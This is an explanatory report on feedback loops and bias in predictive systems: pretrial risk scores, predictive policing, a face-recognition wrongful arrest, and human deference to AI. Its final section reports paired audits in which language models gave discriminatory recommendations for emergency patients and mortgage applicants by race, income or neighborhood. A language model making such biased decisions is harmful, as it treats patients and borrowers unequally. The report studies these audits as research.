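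This comparison depends on how a court weighs its mistakes. Chouldechova cites estimates that releasing someone who reoffends is 2.6 to 15 times as bad as wrongly treating someone as high-risk, which favors a stricter rule. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried weighting each type of mistake up to 100 times as heavily as the other. The judge was clearly better than the PSA when unnecessary bail counted heavily. The result was unclear when it counted least, and the PSA was not clearly better at any weight.

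The trial is good evidence that the PSA would not help much in Dane County, but it covered only that county, which already released most people without bail. A more accurate score might help more in a court with harsher or less consistent judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues' results weaken the argument that judges should simply defer to such scores, because deferring to the PSA in this trial would have made decisions more punitive as well as more consistent.

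### Use of risk scores by 2026

Many places kept their risk scores or expanded their use after the COMPAS dispute, although California voters in 2020 rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that Dane County would provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report on the county's own trial of the score.

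Policy Research examined how well the PSA performed, overall and by demographic group, in 4,570 cases in Pennington County, South Dakota. Like ProPublica, it counted arrests as new crime.

Another randomized trial of the PSA took place in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (2026) explains that Utah judges made their first release decisions from electronic files, without a hearing, and that the researchers could see everything the judge saw. In Dane County, lawyers sometimes told the judge about a defendant's job or family, and the researchers had no record of it. The Utah data therefore make it easier to compare people whom judges had the same reasons to release or detain, and so to estimate what would have happened under a different decision.

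## Police patrols sent by predictions from police records

Unlike COMPAS, which predicts what a person will do, place-based predictive policing predicts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. It learns from crimes that police have recorded, and officers record more crime in the places they patrol. The predictions can therefore affect the data used to make later predictions, which makes predictive policing a standard example of a feedback loop.

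### How the software chooses places

The best-known product is PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed from a model of earthquake aftershocks. The Markup (2021) describes it as reportedly the most widely used. The idea is that one burglary makes another nearby more likely, because the same burglars return or because the place is an easy target. The predicted crime rate in area $r$ at time $t$ is

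$$\lambda_r(t)=\mu_r+\sum_{t_i<t}\theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega(t-t_i)},$$

where $\mu_r$ is the area's background rate, each $t_i$ is the time of an earlier recorded crime there, $\theta$ sets how many further crimes each one triggers and $\omega$ how quickly the effect fades. The software then marks the boxes with the highest rates, each 500 feet square, for extra patrols. It uses only the type, place and time of past crimes and no information about individuals.

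Police records include crimes that residents report, such as burglaries, and crimes that officers discover, such as drug possession. Both sources can be biased, because people who distrust the police may report fewer crimes and discovered crimes depend directly on where officers patrol. Discovered crimes can therefore drive a feedback loop even if residents' behavior never changes.

### A simulation with Oakland's drug records

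Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested how much this matters in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They estimated where drug users lived in Oakland by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population matching the city's demographics, then compared this with where police made drug arrests in 2010. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

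Lum and Isaac then ran a simulation, applying PredPol's published algorithm to the police's drug records for every day of 2011, with no officers following its predictions. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. They compared the targeting with estimated drug use and not with the racial gap in the police records, so this result does not show whether the algorithm amplified the records' bias or inherited it.

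In a second simulation, the researchers tested the effect of feedback. Whenever the algorithm targeted a place, they added 20% to the crimes recorded there and used the new total in later predictions. The predictions for targeted places rose further and further above those for other places.

The drug-use estimates can be challenged because they apply national survey answers to one city and assume that people commit drug crimes where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the researchers reply that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. They add that the feedback result doesn't depend on the estimates being accurate. The result still depends on patrols finding more crime, and the 20% figure for that was an assumption.

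### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past patrols recorded 60 incidents in the first and 40 in the second. Suppose also that, from now on, police record crimes only where they patrol.

If police divide patrols in proportion to the record, the first district gets 60% of patrols and, on average, 60% of newly recorded incidents. Its share of the record stays at 60%, so the bias persists without growing. If police instead send every patrol to the district with more records, the next 100 recorded incidents all come from the first district. That raises its share of the record to 160 of 200, or 80%. After 900 new incidents, its share would be 96%.

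The data and the crime rates are the same in both cases, so the rule for allocating patrols determines whether the bias persists or grows. Software that marks only the highest-ranked boxes is closer to sending every patrol to the top district than to proportional patrols. Sending every patrol to the top district works like the hospital's cut-off in the first section.

### The urn model and a proposed correction

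In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues worked out the long-run effects of proportional patrols. They represent the record as an urn with one ball for each incident, colored by district. Each day police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same color.

When both districts have equal crime and start with $n_A$ and $n_B$ incidents, the first district's share eventually settles at a random value drawn from the distribution

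$$\text{Beta}(n_A,\,n_B),\qquad\text{with mean }\frac{n_A}{n_A+n_B}.$$

In the example, this value falls between about 50% and 69% in 95% of cases. If the record had started with only 6 and 4 incidents, the range would be 30% to 86%. Either way, the result depends on the starting record and chance, and the system never detects that the districts are equal.

Unequal crime rates lead to a more extreme result. If a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the second district provably gets all the patrols eventually, but this can take a very long time. Starting from 50 incidents each and ignoring chance, the second district would need about 7,000 new incidents, and so nearly 70,000 patrols, to reach even a 60% share. The process is much faster if the system stops counting old records, because each new incident then has more weight. PredPol does this, as did Ensign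 and colleagues' simulations, where each ball in an urn had a 1% chance of disappearing every day.

Those simulations used the Oakland data. One compared the area with the most recorded drug incidents (609) to a randomly chosen area with 7. Estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first area, so that area should have received 61% of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share approached 100%.

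Including crimes reported by residents in the data greatly weakens the effect. Ensign and colleagues emphasize that this cannot remove it entirely, but by their own formula the remaining error can be small. With reported and discovered crimes weighted equally, the district with the 11% rate ends up with 53.6% of patrols, when its correct share is 52.4%. This assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere. In the researchers' simulations of PredPol itself, however, the system still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents in the data.

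They propose a correction that leaves the software alone and filters its input. Police discard each discovered incident with a probability equal to the share of patrols its district receives. With patrol shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ and true crime rates $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the expected additions to the two districts' records are

$$p_A\,\lambda_A\,p_B\quad\text{and}\quad p_B\,\lambda_B\,p_A.$$

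The patrol shares cancel in the ratio of one district's new records to the other's, so that ratio reflects only the crime rates. In the 60–40 example, police would keep 40% of the incidents found in the first district and 60% of those found in the second. The first district's share would fall on average to 55% after 100 kept incidents and to 51% after 900.

In simulations of PredPol, the correction moved predictions to roughly the right ratio, but they remained noisy. It cannot help if a district gets no patrols, because there is nothing from that district to keep. It also relies on officers on patrol finding crime at the rate it occurs. If they search people more aggressively in one district, the filtered record will still be biased.

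### What the Los Angeles trial could detect

The main field evidence on race comes from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 marked boxes. The map came from either PredPol's algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random, and officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compares arrests on algorithm days with arrests on analyst days. The table sums the paper's figures for the three divisions, adjusted for unequal numbers of algorithm and analyst days in one of them.

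| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| **All arrests in the divisions** | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black | 41% | 41% |
| Latino | 45% | 46% |
| White | 14% | 13% |
| **Arrests inside the marked boxes** | 169 | 326 |
| Black | 49% | 56% |
| Latino | 40% | 34% |
| White | 12% | 10% |

Across the divisions, the racial mix of arrests was almost identical on algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled on algorithm days, but the algorithm's boxes also contained about twice as many reported crimes, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. This is good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm did not greatly change who was arrested overall.

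The evidence from inside the boxes is weaker. The Black share of arrests was 7 percentage points higher on algorithm days, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Brantingham and colleagues correctly report no significant difference, but the data fit anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about 16 points.

The trial also could not show whether both methods were biased. If analysts and the algorithm both sent officers to over-policed areas, the comparison would show no difference. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether arrests were biased to begin with, or whether stops and searches changed. The design was not suited to detecting a feedback loop either. Because the maps alternated at random, crimes recorded on an algorithm day could also influence the analysts' later maps, so a bias that built up over months could affect both kinds of day equally.

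The algorithm in Los Angeles predicted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report. The trial therefore does not contradict the Oakland simulation, which used drug crimes. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if such software uses arrests or crimes that depend on police discretion. Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol and were its directors, as they disclose in the published version.

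When predictions are based on reported crime, patrols may lower an area's predicted rate rather than raise it, because if they deter burglars, victims report fewer burglaries. The urn model leaves this out because its crime rates are fixed. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2021) found that police presence directed by an algorithm reduced serious property crime in a large US jurisdiction. In the Los Angeles trial, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the results were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better.

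Other trials found little benefit. The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) describes an experiment in Philadelphia in which marked police cars in predicted areas reduced property crime by 31%, or only three crimes in three months. Violent crime did not change. A randomized trial of another model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful reduction in property crime.

Jerry Ratcliffe, who worked on the Philadelphia experiment, argues for comparing these systems with what police already do. Sergeants have long sent extra officers to areas where they expected crime, and their decisions were less transparent and had biases of their own. This is a fair argument for the kind of comparison made in Los Angeles. It also gives police a reason to choose their data carefully, as Ratcliffe's team did by leaving out arrests and other data that police generate.

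### Why more data may not help

As with the hospital's records, collecting more data from a biased source only increases confidence in the wrong answer. In the 60–40 example with proportional patrols, the first district's share has a margin of error of about 10 points after 100 incidents, which barely excludes the true figure of 50%. If the share is still 60% after 10,000 incidents, the margin is 1 point.

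*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* found that additional data can make a model both worse and overconfident. One experiment predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000. The researchers treated the income labels as biased against women. They created "true" labels by changing some women's labels to "more than $50,000" until the same share of women and men had that label. They trained a model on the original labels, starting with 10 people and adding up to 200, and chose whom to add using a method designed to improve both fairness and accuracy.

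As the data grew, the gap in accuracy between men and women narrowed when measured against the original labels but widened when measured against the true ones. The original labels also made predictions look less accurate for men, when they were actually less accurate for women. A method meant to help the group with less accurate predictions can therefore help the wrong group.

The same pattern appeared when a model learned to detect offensive language in 1,471 tweets. The researchers deliberately gave each tweet the label from the available annotator most biased against African American English, so this was a worst case. Neither experiment involved policing, but a police department that judges its predictions against its own records could make the same mistake.

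### Use in the United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, police have largely moved away from stand-alone prediction software. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after the police department's inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was founded, banned predictive policing the same year. A 2023 analysis of about 23,600 PredPol predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched reported crimes, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026).

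Companies still sell crime prediction, but inside larger products. SoundThinking took over the clients of PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica, and now sells prediction as part of a wider package. The R Street Institute notes that marketing has shifted from "predicting crime" to "data fusion", or combining many police databases. *A company linked to Palantir sells controversial data analysis software* (Firstenberg, December 2026) reported that many police agencies in the San Francisco Bay Area were buying such software from a company called Peregrine. Critics fear that the software will increase racial profiling. When prediction is one feature among many, outsiders may find it harder to learn which records it uses and where it sends officers.

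Police use of predictive systems remains widespread in the United Kingdom, where the EU's ban on some crime prediction does not apply. In February 2025, Amnesty International UK reported that at least 33 police forces, almost three quarters of the total, had used such systems, including 32 that had used location-based ones. It called for a ban, arguing that the systems rely on discriminatory data. The count includes past use and several kinds of tool, so it does not show how many forces currently use predictions to direct patrols.

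The British government is expanding police AI. IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) describes a national hub, announced in June, that is meant to speed up investigations and automate paperwork, potentially freeing 3,000 officers for other duties. *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a petition by the civil-rights group Liberty, calls for compulsory independent testing before police use any AI system and continuous monitoring afterwards. For patrol software, such tests would need a measure of crime that does not depend on where officers go, such as a survey asking residents whether they have been victims.

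## Human checks influenced by the machine's output

Institutions that use a predictive system usually leave the final decision to a person. Judges can overrule a risk score, and insurance staff can, at least in principle, overrule a predicted length of stay. Human review protects people only if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the system's, meaning the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong when the system is wrong than when it is right. A reviewer who has seen the system's answer, or who works from evidence the system selected, can easily repeat its mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that the system is right.

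### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. A security camera filmed him, but the picture was dark, his hat hid part of his face and he never looked at the camera. Detroit police sent a still image to the Michigan State Police for a face-recognition search. Face-recognition software converts each face into a numerical code, compares the code with those of the photos in a database and typically lists the closest matches. It can find similar faces even if the culprit is not in the database. This search returned an expired driver's license photo of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a Detroit suburb.

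According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), published by the American Civil Liberties Union, which helped represent Williams, Detective Donald Bussa then put Williams's current license photo in a lineup with photos of five other people. He chose a Shinola security consultant as the witness. She had not been in the store that day and had only watched the video, and she already knew face recognition had produced the lead. She compared the six photos with a still from the video while Bussa stood a few feet away, and picked Williams.

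Bussa then asked for an arrest warrant. The ACLU's complaint alleges that he mentioned the match but left out that the witness had never seen the thief, that the search had failed to match Williams's current license photo, and that police had a license plate, unconnected to Williams, from related thefts. A magistrate approved the warrant. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in jail. He had been driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft.

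Detroit later settled without admitting liability, so no court has ruled on these allegations, but James Craig, then the police chief, publicly called the investigation "sloppy". Three people could have stopped the arrest, but none had an independent view of the case. Bussa started from the match, the witness had only the video that led to the match, and the magistrate knew only what Bussa passed on.

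### Why the witness's choice added little

A lineup tests a suspicion by placing the suspect among people known to be innocent, called fillers. If the suspect is also innocent and looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, a witness who always picks someone from a lineup of six will pick the suspect about one time in six. A face-recognition search removes this protection because it selects people who resemble the culprit, so an innocent person it selects will probably look more like the culprit than the fillers do.

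Suppose police have 100 suspects, half of them guilty. Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 80% of the time and an innocent lookalike 60% of the time.

| | Innocent suspects look no more like the culprit than the fillers | Innocent suspects are lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects picked, out of 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Innocent suspects picked, out of 50 | 8 | 30 |
| Share of picked suspects who are guilty | 83% | 57% |

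In the ordinary lineup, being picked raises the chance that a suspect is guilty from 50% to 83%. With lookalikes, it rises only to 57%. The general rule is

$$\frac{P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{picked})}{P(\text{innocent}\mid\text{picked})}=\frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})}\times\frac{P(\text{picked}\mid\text{guilty})}{P(\text{picked}\mid\text{innocent})}.$$

The last fraction measures how much the witness adds, where 1 means the witness adds nothing. It is 4.8 in the ordinary lineup and 1.3 in the lineup with lookalikes.

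The result also depends on how often the software's leads are right. Craig once said that face recognition used by itself would misidentify people 96% of the time. That was a remark, not a measurement, but if only 4% of leads were right, a lineup with lookalikes would raise the chance that the suspect was guilty from 4% to about 5%.

An eyewitness may remember something the camera missed, such as the thief's height or voice. The Shinola consultant had no such memory. Her opinion had some value, because she could have noticed a difference that the software had overlooked, but she was judging from the same poor image.

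Phone records, DNA and a suspect's whereabouts are better evidence because any errors in them would have different causes from the machine's. Police had some of this evidence in other cases. Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers who compiled a list of wrongful arrests in April 2026, describe how police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. In New York, Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

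### The Detroit settlement

Williams sued in 2021, and Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, according to Fortune (2024). The city also accepted new rules, which are enforceable until June 2028 under the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a lineup identification. They also need independent, reliable evidence, and they must have some of it before they hold the lineup. They may use face recognition only to investigate serious violent crimes and home invasions, which would have excluded the Shinola theft.

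The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) describes a lineup built on a face match as "rigged". Under the new rules for lineups, the officer running one must not know who the suspect is, and nobody may tell the witness about the match. The witness sees one photo at a time and reports how confident they are in any identification. Showing the photos separately makes it harder to compare them and pick whoever looks most like the culprit. A close lookalike could still mislead a careful witness, so the requirement for independent evidence is the more important protection.

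The rules also require a second examiner and a supervisor to approve each match. This may catch careless errors, but both reviewers look at the same two faces and already know that the software matched them. A more useful rule requires the report on a match to state how many other photos of the person were in the database. If the software matched an old photo of someone but not a recent one, as allegedly happened with Williams, that is a reason to doubt the match.

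The choice of database remains a risk. Detroit's searches start with a collection that includes mugshots, so people whom police have arrested before are more likely to be falsely matched. If past arrests were biased against a group, its members face a higher risk of a false match.

### Known wrongful arrests and what the count omits

Williams's arrest was the first publicly reported case of its kind, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, published in June 2026, gives the latest count of 15 people in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gave a count of at least nine as of March 2026.

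Yu and Wessler name 14 of these people, most of them Black. At least seven of the arrests followed a lineup that included the person the software had selected. In other cases, the only confirmation was an officer's comparison of the photos. Maryland police relied on such a comparison to obtain warrants for Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail.

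The true number is probably higher. A defendant who never learns that police used face recognition cannot report a false match, and someone who pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence may never clear their name. The count also leaves out people whom police questioned but did not arrest. Even some public cases are missing from the list of 14, such as that of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024.

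Calculating an error rate from the count would also require knowing how many searches police ran and how many arrests followed. Detroit publishes some of this information. Biometric Update reports that Detroit police ran 100 searches in 2023, one of which led to the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. One known wrongful arrest in 100 searches is a minimum for that city and year, and it is a poor guide to other places, since Detroit attracted attention because of its mistakes. The settlement also required Detroit to audit every arrest and warrant that followed a face-recognition lead between 2017 and August 2023, and to record whether independent evidence supported it. Similar audits elsewhere would show how often police relied on the software alone, including when its match was correct.

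The racial pattern has several possible causes. The ACLU's complaint cites NIST tests in which many algorithms produced more false matches for people of African and East Asian origin than for Eastern Europeans. Police may also search more often for Black suspects or do less to check those matches. The 15 cases are too few to separate these explanations, and they depend too much on who found a lawyer.

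### Warnings to police

Written warnings have not prevented these arrests. Police in Florence had a policy of treating face matches only as leads. Osorio alleges that a detective still relied on a match alone to accuse him of check fraud, which the detective denies. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

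These cases show that a warning can fail when nothing forces the officer to look for other evidence. They do not prove that warnings are useless, because no lawsuit follows when an officer heeds a warning and drops a bad lead. Detroit's rule is stricter than the principle in the Kentucky ruling because it also specifies that a lineup is not enough corroboration. Indiana has put a similar rule into law.

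### An experiment on learning a machine's bias

The arrests show that people can repeat a machine's mistake, but not how much the machine influenced them, because nobody knows what the same detective or witness would have decided without it. Glickman and Sharot measured this influence directly in experiments with a total of 1,401 people, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024).

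In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces. Each set appeared for half a second, and the person judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. It classified 65% of them as more sad, amplifying the bias from 3 percentage points to 15.

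To find out why, they trained the network on other versions of the labels.

| Training labels | Share of labels that were correct | Excess of "more sad" in the labels | Excess in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers with a slight lean | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

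The network inherited the bias when the labels were otherwise accurate and amplified it when they were noisy. When the labels were random, the faces did not help predict them, so the network's output was always the slightly more common label, as with the cut-off in the hospital example.

Another 50 people worked with the network trained on people's answers. They first did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then did 300 more trials in which they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed, they switched 33% of the time.

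More importantly, their first answers changed too. The share that were "more sad" averaged 56.3% over the 300 trials, rising from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. People gave each of these answers before seeing the network's judgment of that set of faces, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answer. Asking reviewers to record their own opinion before they see the machine's is a sensible way to keep them independent in a single case, but this result suggests that it may not work over hundreds of cases.

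A comparison group of 50 saw other people's answers instead of the network's and showed no significant change. Part of the difference came from what people believed about the source. When Glickman and Sharot presented human answers as an AI's, people switched in 32% of disagreements, compared with 11% when they knew the answers were human. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, people switched in 17%. The label "AI" therefore affected switching more than the answers themselves did.

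The network was right 66% of the time, slightly more often than the people who had trained it, so deferring to it was reasonable. But someone who did so could become both more accurate and more biased. An employer that judged its reviewers only by their accuracy might see this as an improvement.

The experiment has limits as a guide to policing or medicine. The participants were paid volunteers recruited online, and they had half a second to look, no other evidence and little to lose. A detective has time to check an alibi, although Williams's case shows that not every detective does. The researchers did not train a new network on the answers of people the first network had influenced, so they showed one pass through the feedback loop but did not show that the bias keeps growing. They also do not know how long the effect lasts.

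### Accurate advice and unnoticed influence

To test whether good advice helps, a second experiment had 120 people estimate what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. They worked in turn with an algorithm that was always correct, one whose estimates were about 25 percentage points too high and one that made random errors. As before, they answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate.

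With the accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased one, their tendency to guess too high rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. In follow-up tests with 50 people each, both effects grew with practice. People therefore learn from accurate and biased machines alike. A reviewer can benefit from working with an accurate system, but still becomes less independent and less likely to notice if the system later starts making mistakes.

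The participants also misjudged the machine's effect on them. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were about equally large relative to their starting point. A hospital or police department therefore cannot rely on its staff to report whether the software is swaying them. It could instead give a random sample of cases to reviewers who do not use the system and compare their decisions with those of staff who do.

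## Language models tested on patients, borrowers and defendants

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. It can then answer questions on almost any subject, including a patient's symptoms or a loan application. An auditor could examine the hospital risk score's single training label, medical cost, but a language model has no such label. It learns mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes, some of it prejudiced, and then from people's ratings of its answers. Researchers therefore test it by giving it the same case several times and changing only the identity of the person described.

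### How a paired test works

Economists devised this kind of test to study employers. They sent out otherwise identical résumés under different names and found that White-sounding names received more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. With a language model, a researcher takes $n$ cases, gets the model's decision $f(x_i,g)$ on each case $x_i$ under identity $g$, and averages the differences between two identities:

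$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x_i,A)-f(x_i,B)\big].$$

The two versions differ only in the person's identity, so a consistent difference in the model's answers must come from that identity. The researcher does not need to know the right answer to any case, which avoids the problem of selective labels.

Language models often change their answers when the same prompt is run again, which is the main complication in testing them for bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a clinical study that ran the same prompts twice. One model chose a different action 8.7% of the time, and 17.9% of the time when the decision concerned controlled drugs. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. If changing a patient's race alters 10% of a model's answers, rerunning the original prompt might have altered just as many.

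Comparing many identities at once makes noise look even more like bias. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) show that with six identities, the gap between the highest and lowest scores will average about 2.25 times the gap between two reruns, even if the model ignores identity completely, because six random numbers spread out more than two. The researchers overlooked this effect in an earlier draft and interpreted a ratio of 2.4 as a substantial disparity.

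### Emergency patients

In a study that *Nature Medicine* published in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran paired tests of nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented. They made 32 versions of each case, one with no identity given and the others describing the patient as, for example, Black, homeless or high-income. The models made recommendations about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation. They gave more than 1.7 million answers in total, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

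The models more often directed patients labeled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that these patterns held in all nine models after correcting for multiple comparisons.

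The largest reported effect was in recommendations for mental health assessments, which some LGBTQIA+ groups received six to seven times as often as clinically indicated, according to TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare*. *AI health literacy* gives the same figure but compares these patients with other groups rather than with what was clinically indicated. Either way, the effect is far too large to be noise. Changing the prompt helped only partly. It reduced the bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, one of the models tested, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

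These models are now old, and later tests suggest that the effect of race has shrunk, though they use different cases and questions. Young and Matthews tested 17 models on pain treatment, where doctors have long given less to minority patients. Fifty of their cases came from Q-Pain, a set of clinician-written cases on which GPT-2 and GPT-3 had shown significant differences by race and gender. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, either by stating them or by changing the name. In the larger of their two studies, they made 1,386 comparisons, of which about 69 would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance, but none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

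The models' ratings of patients' pain differed by less than one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids are less reassuring, because the smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. Most of the models were also small or inexpensive, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five more capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on emergency triage, lending and hiring. They changed only the name on each application or patient file. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. But they used only 12 basic files in each field, and a name is a weaker signal than the explicit labels in Omar's study.

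Other parts of a patient's background still seem to matter. Young and Matthews cite a triage study in which homelessness, substance use or a psychiatric history changed patients' priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance did not.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added demographic descriptions to 150 medical exam questions and gave them to six models. Young and Matthews report that 20.3% of the answers changed. This may be mostly noise, because the figure is within the range that the rerun study found with unchanged prompts, although the tasks were different.

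### Mortgage applicants

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. Public records leave out credit scores, so the researchers gave each application scores of 640, 715 and 790 in turn. At each score, they labeled the applicant once as Black and once as White, which made six versions of each application. GPT-4 Turbo, their main model, then recommended whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

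They estimated the effect of race with the regression

$$y_{im}=\beta_C\,C_{im}+\beta_B\,B_{im}+\phi_i+u_{im},$$

where $y_{im}$ is the recommendation for version $m$ of application $i$, $C$ is the credit score, $B$ is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a White one, and $u$ is random error. The term $\phi_i$ absorbs everything that the six versions share, such as income and loan size, so $\beta_B$ measures only the effect of the label.

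GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical White applicants and offered them interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Raising an applicant's credit score by 61 points increased the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points, so a Black applicant needed a score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval. Getting the same interest rate required a score about 30 points higher. Across eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, the average credit score gap for approval was about 52 points.

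The 120-point figure is less precise than it sounds. GPT-4 Turbo approved about nine in ten applications, so credit scores had little influence on approval. The equivalent is calculated by dividing the approval gap by the effect of each credit-score point, so a small effect produces a large equivalent. For White applicants alone, 61 points raised approval by only 1.9 percentage points. At that rate, the equivalent would be more than 270 points, well beyond the experiment's 150-point range. The interest-rate figure is more meaningful because the model's rates depended heavily on credit scores.

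With a credit score of 654 and an average loan of $334,000, a Black borrower would still pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years because of the difference in rates.

Bowen and colleagues also varied the way they signaled race and the instructions they gave.

| Signal and instruction | Approval gap | Interest rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Race stated, model told to "use no bias" | None detected | 0.14 points |
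| Race stated, model told to obey fair-lending laws | About 70% smaller | About 30% smaller |
| Black-sounding or White-sounding name | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| City with many or few Black residents | None detected | 0.06 points |

The instruction to use no bias removed the approval gap and 60% of the gap in rates, even though it did not mention race. Leaving race out of the prompt may be more reliable. On a separate set of real loans, after adjustment for credit risk, the model's rates showed a racial gap only when the prompt included the borrower's race. Black and White borrowers in that set fell behind on their payments about equally often, so the gap did not reflect a difference in risk.

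All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and the name effect has since shrunk. Vohra and Ravikiran found no detectable difference by name in lending. Neighborhood still affects decisions, at least in small models. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and made a copy of each, set in a mostly White area of the same city with a similar income level. The prompt gave the percentage of minority residents but not the applicant's race. Three of the four models denied the minority-area version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the applications, compared with 34.0% when the same applications were set in White areas.

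Real lenders had refused every application in this study, so many were probably borderline cases, where a cut-off amplifies bias most. This is one reason the gaps could be larger than in Bowen's experiment, where the model approved most applications. The study also used models far smaller than the leading ones, and its prompts gave the area's minority percentage, which a lender would have little reason to include. The study shows that some models lenders could easily run themselves are biased, but it provides little evidence about the strongest current models.

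Anti-bias instructions did not work reliably here. Agarwal and colleagues tried several, including one telling the models to ignore the neighborhood's racial makeup, and some combinations of model and instruction widened the gap. Morla and colleagues describe a similar finding by Karvonen and Marks in hiring, where anti-bias instructions worked in short, artificial prompts but stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail. A lender that relies on such an instruction should therefore test it on complete application files.

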